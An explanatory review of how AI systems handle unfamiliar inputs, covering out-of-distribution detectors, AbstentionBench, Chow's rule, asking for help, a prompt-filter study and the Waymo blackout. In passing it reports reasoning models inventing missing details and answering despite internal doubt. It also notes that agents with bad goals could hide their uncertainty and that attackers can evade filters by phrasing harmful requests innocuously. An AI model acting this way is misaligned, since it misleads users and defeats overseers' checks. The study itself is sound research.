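One of the additional solutions concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are large enough sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The disproof cost $405 in the original run, which was over budget, so it did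 not count.

The low score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing proofs in Lean adds a lot of work. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model's 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before translating all of it into Lean.

A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the solution, but it may have combined familiar methods in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known technique. One of Astra's proofs, of a conjecture from 1962, is a surprisingly short counting argument. In repeated attempts at another conjecture, Astra produced four proofs that appear to use three distinct arguments, which makes it less likely that it was reproducing one hidden source. Mathematicians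 have not yet had time to judge how new the ideas are.

By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions show that AI can solve more of the problems than the fixed-budget run suggested, but they cannot be compared with Astra's score of two because they did not follow the same limits. Every solution appeared after June 2026, the latest published training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested, so those models could not have learned them from the literature.

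### Better generalisation or broader training?

Some of these successes required more than recalling stored answers. CLIP still did well without its closest training examples, Astra learned the rules of individual games, and mathematicians had no solutions to the Erdős problems for the model to copy. But broader training has probably made many tasks less new than they look. The ARC puzzles are the clearest example, and the letter puzzles suggest that a few examples may be enough to turn failure into success.

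Both explanations can be true of the same model. Practice on thousands of different games could teach a general method: try each control, record what changes, guess a rule and test it. A model that applies this method to another game is generalising, even though its developer widened the training data to make that possible. People also learn a new board game faster if they have played many others. (Whether broad training has the same effect on a system's values is a separate question.)

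The explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that developers cannot easily train models on. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate an area when they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. A program can check whether a game has been won, and Lean can verify a proof, so developers can generate almost unlimited training examples in these areas. The best evidence of success on new tasks comes from such areas. That evidence gives much less reason to expect success at a task like settling a new kind of legal dispute, where no program can tell whether the result is right.

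An experiment like the one with deleted storms would be more informative. A developer could remove one family of tasks from a large model's training data and then test the model on those tasks. It would be hard to decide what else to remove. If the family were chess, for example, the developer would have to choose whether to keep draughts, books about strategy and stories in which the characters play chess.

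## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose, so they have to compute the score from numbers the classifier already produces.

### Scores from the output layer

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability a classifier gives to its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats a low value as a sign of novelty, but warns that the raw number is misleading as a measure of confidence. A detector can still work if the number is lower for novel inputs than for familiar ones. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was far too confident about images of house numbers, but it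 was more confident about images from its own classes, and a detector can use that gap.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −3. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) keeps the size by using the *energy*, E(x) = −log Σ exp(fₖ(x)), where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. The two sets of logits above have energies of about −10 and −5. The method treats inputs with higher energy as less familiar. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

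The researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then tested the detectors on six collections of unfamiliar ones. On average, the softmax score accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score accepted 33.0%.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that energy, a score computed from a model's logits, tracks how probable an input is, because training lowers the energy of familiar examples. But the usual loss does not determine the energy. Adding 5 to every logit for an input lowers its energy by 5 and leaves its loss unchanged. Kang and colleagues found that many unfamiliar patterns produce smaller activations, which is a likelier reason the score works. If so, it should fail on unfamiliar inputs that produce larger activations. For example, if a sensor fault multiplied an input's values by a thousand, that input could look more familiar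 than any training example.

*TriScore* (2026) also points out that some classes have larger logits than others across all familiar data. If logits for trucks are usually 3 higher than logits for cats, a strange object that vaguely resembles a truck can have a lower energy than an ordinary cat. The remedy is to subtract each class's average logit before computing the energy.

### Distance between features

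Other detectors use the activations of the last hidden layer, called *features*. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features z are from the average features μ_c of each class c, and the score is the smallest value of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) across the classes. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. For example, if two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 5 away from the average adds 25 to the score for the first and 0.25 for the second.

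### Training on example outliers

A detector may do better if its training includes examples of what to reject. In *outlier exposure*, engineers collect images from outside the classifier's categories and train the network to assign them equal probability across all classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with Liu and colleagues' method, which trains the network to give familiar images a lower energy score than outliers. Using a large collection of web images as outliers, Liu and colleagues reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy method.

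Those gains depend on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from the training outliers. Such a classifier won't necessarily work on a third kind of input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

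### Density models and simple images

A *density model* learns p(x), the probability density of its inputs, without using labels. Flagging low-density inputs as unfamiliar can fail completely, because the model may assign unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and photos of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that difference is about 3,300 bits, so the house numbers had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher.

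Two other types of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood, with a score of 0.589. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

A model can assign a higher probability density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose it treats each input as 3,072 independent values drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log of an input's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. For a familiar input, this sum is close to 3,072 and almost always between about 2,840 and 3,310. If the values of unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but half the variance, the sum is around 1,536. Their density is therefore higher by a factor of about e⁷⁶⁸, even though the model would practically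 never generate such an input.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in much this way, with similar average pixel values and less variation. In their phrase, the one collection "sits inside of" the other. When they made images greyer, which shrinks the variation, the likelihood rose as the explanation predicts. (Their derivation uses an approximation and a restricted version of Glow, but the effect was the same in the full version.)

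*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes the same thing in terms of probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume. Simple images can vary in only a few independent ways, so they occupy a tiny volume, where even a high density gives very little probability. The paper's detector therefore estimates both an input's likelihood and the number of ways it could vary locally, and does much better than a detector that uses likelihood alone.

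### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually compare detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a random novel input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. Zech and colleagues used the same measure for pneumonia. If four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and two novel ones score 4 and 5, the novel input scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

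AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one, so a method with a higher AUROC can still perform worse in practice. On pictures of textures, for example, the energy score of Liu and colleagues wrongly accepted 52.8% of unfamiliar images, compared with 59.3% for the softmax score, even though its AUROC was lower (0.852 against 0.885).

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare novel inputs are. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs are novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones. It catches 95 novel inputs but also flags 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are novel.

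This is a good detector by research standards. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. Its performance is also close to the best result from Liu and colleagues, whose energy-trained network caught 96.7% of unfamiliar images while rejecting 5% of familiar ones. For half its alarms to be real at its current catch rate, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,050 familiar inputs.

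Novel inputs are easier to detect when many arrive together. A hospital that runs 1,000 X-rays a day through this detector will see about 50 alarms on a normal day, give or take 7. If a new scanner starts to supply a tenth of the images and the detector catches 95% of those, the count rises to about 140. The total makes the change obvious within a day, even though each alarm is weak evidence on its own. Counting alarms doesn't help to identify a single unusual patient, who adds at most one alarm to the total.

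### When is detection learnable?

Better detectors would ease the problem, so it matters whether there is a limit to how good they can get. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. A "situation" here is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel. The paper calls detection *learnable* for a set of possible situations if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in every one of them as its training data grows. A single formula must also bound the rate of improvement across the whole set.

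A system cannot, in general, learn to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if their distributions may overlap. Suppose familiar loads on a spring are spread evenly between 0 and 10 newtons. Novel loads might be concentrated between 9 and 10, so that most loads in that range are novel and the best detector rejects them, or they might be concentrated between 0 and 1. The training data contains only familiar loads, so the learner produces the same detector in both cases, and that detector is wrong in at least one of them.

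Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains impossible even when no input can be both familiar and novel, at least under certain conditions on the detectors a learner can choose from. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed those conditions and relaxed the definition of learnability. Under their definition, called *non-uniform* learnability, the learner can determine when it has drawn enough examples, so the number can differ from one situation to another. They proved that detection remains impossible even then, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

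Any finite sample of familiar inputs fits many situations that call for different detectors. Suppose familiar loads can take any value between 0 and 10 newtons, and all novel loads are heavier. In another case, the familiar loads are a billion particular values between 0 and 10, and the novel loads are other values in that range. Familiar and novel loads do not overlap in either case. But a thousand familiar examples would look the same in both, and the right detector for the first case would accept almost every novel load in the second as familiar. More data would eventually reveal the list of a billion values, because values would start to repeat. But however much data the learner uses, there is a longer list that it could not distinguish from a continuous range.

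Nobody expects real inputs to behave like the second world, and ruling that world out makes detection possible again. Garov and Chaudhuri examine whether several assumptions rule it out.

| Assumption | Learnable if the learner chooses when to stop? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are separated by at least a known distance | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs span a limited range |
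| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs span a limited range |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

The algorithm is simplest when novel inputs are known to lie more than some distance τ from all familiar ones. Any point within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so the detector accepts those points and rejects everything else. With enough examples, the balls of radius τ around them cover nearly all the familiar data, but the number needed can be very large. With τ = 1, covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 10 takes at least 3.9 billion balls, and images have thousands of dimensions.

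Fang and colleagues also have positive results. When familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, standard neural networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because their pixels can be filled in only finitely many ways, but a guarantee that might require seeing most of those images is of no practical use. More helpfully, their theory supports detection when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. As with prediction outside the data, success depends on an assumption that has to come from somewhere other than the training examples.

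### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a detector built on a classifier measures either whether the network's features are unusual or whether the network is unsure which label to give, and that neither is the same as the input being out of distribution.

To show the error with feature-based detection, they trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, because telling cats from vehicles didn't require them, so the dogs' features were almost the same as the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

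Label uncertainty fails in a different way, because it can be high for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry one label, so a network shown a desk with a keyboard and a mug will be uncertain which label applies. When Li and colleagues compared photographs like this with images of new categories, scores based on uncertainty distinguished the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, as they were about familiar images.

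Density models avoid both errors but have one of their own. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the familiar curve perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855. A terrible model, centred far below 0, assigns lower density to higher values. Its AUROC is 0.921 because the novel values happen to be higher. Whether an input is probably novel depends on p(x | novel)/p(x), and the familiar data provides no information about p(x | novel).

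Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and new categories, to measure how well the two could be separated with full information. Even with a very large network pre-trained on web images, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features, which slightly overstates the result, since a more flexible classifier might do better. Real detectors did clearly worse than the linear classifier because they had no information about which features mattered. On smaller networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over ten points on average, but the features that worked best for one kind of novel image worked worse for others.

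Outlier exposure improved detection of most new categories, but it also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10% on familiar categories shown in altered form. A network trained to give low confidence on unusual images also does so on those it could have classified correctly.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the closest thing to a reply from people who build and test detectors, attributes part of their poor record to the tests. One widely used benchmark had put a category from the training data in its "out-of-distribution" set, the same kind of error as the receipts in RVL-CDIP. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly treated that category as familiar. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC to 0.911. But the paper presents its finding as complementary to the critique, and reports a similar gap between detectors and a classifier that has seen the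 novel data.

Garov and Chaudhuri partially defend detectors by observing that they work reasonably well in practice, perhaps because real data has helpful properties that worst-case theorems don't account for. The cats and dogs example shows that no score computed from a classifier is reliable for every kind of novelty, and the theorems support this conclusion. But a particular detector may still be useful in a particular hospital, where staff can test it on the scanners and diseases they are worried about. For deciding which answers to trust, label uncertainty is often useful in itself, since a radiologist may want to see an ambiguous familiar X-ray as much as a novel one.

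### Signs of ignorance in a language model

A language model gives every word a probability, so it can be used to measure the average surprise of a text, but this is not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar input. A language model is a density model, and repetitive text can have a very high probability for the same reason that a flat grey image does. A low-surprise question can also ask for a fact the model never learned. For example, "In which town was the poet born?" is ordinary English whoever the poet is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as stating incorrect facts with high confidence, which cannot be detected from the fluency of the text alone.

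One option is to have the model state its confidence in each answer. Researchers then check whether that confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Suppose it answers 180 familiar questions and 20 unfamiliar ones, all with 90% confidence, and gets 180 of the 200 right. Its calibration is perfect overall, but it might have answered 175 of the familiar questions correctly and only 5 of the unfamiliar ones, an accuracy of 25% on the unfamiliar questions.

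A model's stated confidence is also text that it learned to produce. Fine-tuning experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues showed that a model can learn to say "I don't know" when it lacks the facts, but only if its training examples link the phrase to missing knowledge. The phrase alone is not evidence that a model has learned this link.

Another option is to ask the system the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Because wording varies, a program first groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If a system is asked ten times where a poet was born and answers Leeds four times, York three times, Hull twice and Bath once, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If all ten answers are Leeds, the entropy is zero.

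Agreement between repeated answers measures something close to label uncertainty, so the two errors that Li and colleagues describe can recur. A model that knows many primes gives varied answers when asked to name any prime number. A model that has learned a common misconception or a stock reply can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is therefore most informative for questions that have one right answer and no popular wrong one. Checking for it also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of attempts.

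A third option is to look inside the model. A researcher can record a model's activations as it reads the names of famous people and of invented ones, then train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, then before the model starts its answer, its activations already contain a sign of whether it recognises the name. The number of active features, which *At the Edge of Understanding* measured, is a similar signal for unfamiliar spelling.

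A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. It may have read thousands of pages about Marie Curie but nothing about her shoe size. Like the linear classifier in Li and colleagues' experiments, a probe of this kind also has the advantage of training on labelled examples of both groups. The most useful image features differed between kinds of novelty, so a probe that detects invented people might miss invented chemicals, and anyone relying on it should test that separately.

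### Treating harmful prompts as unfamiliar ones

Filters that protect chatbots usually learn from examples of harmful prompts, so they can miss new types of attack. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, T3, that learns only from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags whatever differs from them.

T3 uses three existing language networks, each of which turns a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each list, T3 computes four measures of where the prompt lies relative to its neighbours. One measure is whether the prompt is at least as close to some harmless example as that example's nearest neighbours are. A statistical model fitted to the twelve measures for harmless prompts then scores how unusual a new prompt is.

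On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the best version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.994. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful text, it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised filter, although in their results Google's Perspective API did better than DuoGuard, at 51.7%. Even a 2% rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful text is rare. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 4.5% of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

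A larger problem with the comparison is that the harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones came from the same kind of instruction data that T3 had learned from. OffensEval, for example, consists of tweets, so a detector could score well by distinguishing tweets from instructions, without detecting offence at all. A fairer test would add harmless tweets and count how many of them T3 flags.

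The weaker results fit that suspicion. XSTest contains short requests in plain language, so its harmful prompts look much like ordinary ones. The two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68 on it, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard, and they flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful ones. T3 did much better on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97. On OR-Bench, which tests whether filters block harmless prompts that look risky, T3's lowest false alarm rate was 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for Meta's LlamaGuard 3.

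T3's scores also hardly varied across 14 languages, although its harmless examples were in English. Ganguly and colleagues take this to mean that harmful content leaves the same trace in every language. T3 could also be flagging any language other than English, and only tests on harmless prompts in those languages would show which explanation is right. A simpler way for an attacker to evade any detector of this kind is to phrase a harmful request as an ordinary one.

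## What should a system do when it suspects an input is new?

A system that suspects an input is new can answer anyway, abstain, get help from a person, switch to a safe fallback, or adapt. A pneumonia classifier that receives an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner could diagnose it as usual, give no diagnosis, or pass the image to a radiologist. A driverless car can't abstain in the middle of a junction, so it needs a fallback such as pulling over. Adapting means changing how the system behaves under the new conditions, sometimes by updating its parameters.

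### Chow's rule

In the simplest version of this choice, the system either answers or asks a person. The exact solution is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.1 for asking and zero for a correct answer. If the system is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. That is less than 0.1 only when p is above 0.9, so the system should answer if its confidence is above 90% and ask otherwise. In general, if the penalty is E for an error and c for asking, the threshold is 1 − c/E. Raising E to 100 while keeping c at 0.1 raises the threshold to 99.9%.

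The rule works only if p is the real chance of being right. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on a group of unfamiliar images but gets only 60% of them right. Under the rule, it answers, with an average penalty of 0.4 per image, four times the penalty for asking. Hein and colleagues found networks that reported almost total confidence on inputs belonging to none of their classes. Such a network would hardly ever ask for help with them under Chow's rule.

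A model's confidence can still be useful when it doesn't match how often the model is right. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, and more capable ones were no better calibrated. But they tended to give wrong answers lower probabilities than right ones, and this difference was clearer in more capable models.

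In Plaut's simplified example, a model gives a probability of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. If the penalty for asking is 0.3, Chow's threshold is 0.7 and the model answers every question, including those it gets wrong. A threshold of 0.85 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Engineers can find a threshold like this by testing the model on questions with known answers, but it may not work well on questions unlike those.

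Chow's rule also treats each decision separately, with a fixed price for an error and a fixed price for help. Both assumptions can fail.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Most learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees try every possible behaviour and keep what works. Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, objects that nobody wants a robotic surgeon to learn this way. He gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where it receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to "Hell", where it receives 0 forever. An agent that can learn only by trying the actions finds out which is which after its choice has become permanent.

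More training doesn't remove the problem, because no training set covers every situation. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has always worked on a clear surface and now finds a vase there. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A person could watch every action and decide such cases, but this would take too many people, and they might react too slowly. Plaut therefore wants the robot to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives.

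He and his collaborators proved that this can work in principle. In their setup, an agent can ask a mentor, who demonstrates the right action for the current situation. The main assumption, *local generalisation*, is that what the agent learns in one situation transfers to similar ones, and transfers less reliably as the similarity falls. The agent must also be able to measure that similarity exactly. (The proof adds standard technical limits on how complicated the set of possible policies can be.)

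The guarantee is about the agent's *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. Over T steps, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. If the number of questions grew like √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps (1% of the time) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%).

Low regret rules out most irreversible mistakes. Suppose the mentor always reaches Heaven but the agent has a 1% chance of entering Hell at the start. The agent then loses an average of 0.01 reward per step forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T, which contradicts the theorem. The chance of such a mistake must shrink towards zero as T grows. But regret compares the agent only with its mentor, so if the mentor makes a fatal mistake, the agent may make it too.

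Questions become rare because each answer makes a neighbourhood of similar situations familiar. Suppose, for simplicity, that situations are points along a 100-metre corridor and the agent asks only when it is more than a metre from every point where it has asked before. It can then ask at most 100 times, however long it stays there. In many dimensions the number of neighbourhoods can be enormous, as it was for the detectors that cover familiar data with balls. The agent could therefore need more answers than any mentor could give before it becomes self-sufficient. Plaut says that the algorithm is not meant for practical use and that measuring similarity perfectly is unrealistic.

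A second theorem covers agents with no mentor. At each step, the agent either commits to the policy it learned in training or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing in an unfamiliar situation can lead to an arbitrarily large loss, but an agent that abstains never learns what committing would have earned. The proof assumes that situations are independent draws from one distribution and that the reward changes only gradually with distance from familiar ones. Suppose the reward is 2 in a completely familiar situation and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 5, committing loses at most 3, so the agent can risk it and learn from the result. The agent always abstains in very distant situations, even though its policy might work well in some of them. The gradual-change assumption is the weak point, since it fails if one poisonous mushroom grows among edible lookalikes.

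### Agents that ask or quit

Plaut and his collaborators also tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still headed for the right wall. The researchers let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level and measured how much reward it earned for a given rate of asking for help.

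Established out-of-distribution detectors did no better than choosing levels at random. One measured disagreement among several networks, and another drew a boundary around familiar data. The researchers suggest that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually face. It worked better to ask whenever the agent's most likely action had a low probability.

Another method that did well asked with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, the agent has an 18% chance of having asked by step 20 and a 63% chance by step 100. An agent that collects the coin quickly seldom asks, while one stuck at the wall eventually does. But this works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might reach it long before it asked. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

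The researchers had no obvious way to train a mentor for language models that use tools such as web browsers, so they tested quitting instead. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. A longer prompt that required models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

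Anyone could easily add the prompt to an existing system. But it also tells the model to think about safety, and, as Plaut acknowledges, the experiment had no comparison prompt that did so without mentioning quitting. The tasks also tested whether models noticed risk, which is different from noticing that a situation is new.

A more general objection to asking for help is that an agent with bad goals could hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and says he intends the approach as part of training, to produce agents that are uncertain about their objective and so have a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch agents that already have bad goals.

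### Do language models decline when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these are about things nobody knows, contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others are unclear or leave out a key detail. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight. The benchmark counts that as abstention, along with "I don't know" and answers that point out the problem.

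The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things, but close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Larger models did hardly any better, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

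Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training to reason reduced abstention recall by an average of 24%. Recall fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

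Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training favours definite answers, as it did in some of the fine-tuning experiments of Kang, Wallace and colleagues. Some of the evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose during the early stages of fine-tuning, then fell after a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

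A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more unnecessary refusals, so part of the problem is that models don't abstain by default. The measurements are somewhat noisy because a small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have been rewarded for abstaining during training. The benchmark is also only partly about unfamiliar inputs. Its questions about recent events test what models do when the world has changed since training, but other questions are of a familiar kind and just lack a detail.

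### When every car asks at once

Waymo's driverless taxis have a fallback rule and can also ask a person for help. When a traffic light is out, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. If it is unsure, it may wait for a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

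On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with unlit traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At 5:46 p.m., according to text messages in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

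The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though some were due to traffic or other causes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

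SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also reports nearly 1,600 stoppages rather than cars. The accounts otherwise largely agree. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) confirms that cars stalled at junctions and that Waymo halted operations until the next day, and it repeats Waymo's explanation of the delays.

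A single dark traffic light was not new to these cars. The unusual feature was that hundreds of cars met dark lights during the same few hours. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the newest request will take ten minutes to reach a worker. (Waymo has not published the real numbers, and SFCTA reports that it declined to say how many remote operators it has for each car.)

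Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assigns the same penalty to every request for help. Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but it lengthened the wait for every other car. Waiting was not a safe fallback either. Stopping for ten seconds on a quiet street does little harm, but stopping for ten minutes at a busy junction can delay an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote workers treat each car as a separate case.

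Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fairly describes the delay in suspending the service, but the cars' rule for when to request help was part of the same system. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail. Extra staff would help, but a company would have to keep enough of them available for an event that might happen once in several years.

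Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Like a hospital that counts its daily OOD alarms, the company can now notice a change across the fleet that no single car could identify. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they need to ask less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they may do little in an earthquake, the case Koopman wants regulators to ask about. In August 2026, when Waymo was in 15 US cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for.

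### Adapting to unannounced changes

Waymo's engineers adapted the cars after the event. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2019 to 2023, tested whether agents could adapt by themselves, during a task, to changes that neither they nor their designers had expected. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that researchers often test their own agents, so the "novelty" in a test seldom surprises the designer. DARPA therefore had ten teams build agents and six separate teams evaluate them.

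The tasks included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and image recognition. In each trial, an agent first faced ordinary versions of the task. Then, without warning, the evaluators changed something and left the change in place. They varied when they did this over many trials. By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle eight types of change in three of these domains and in a military one.

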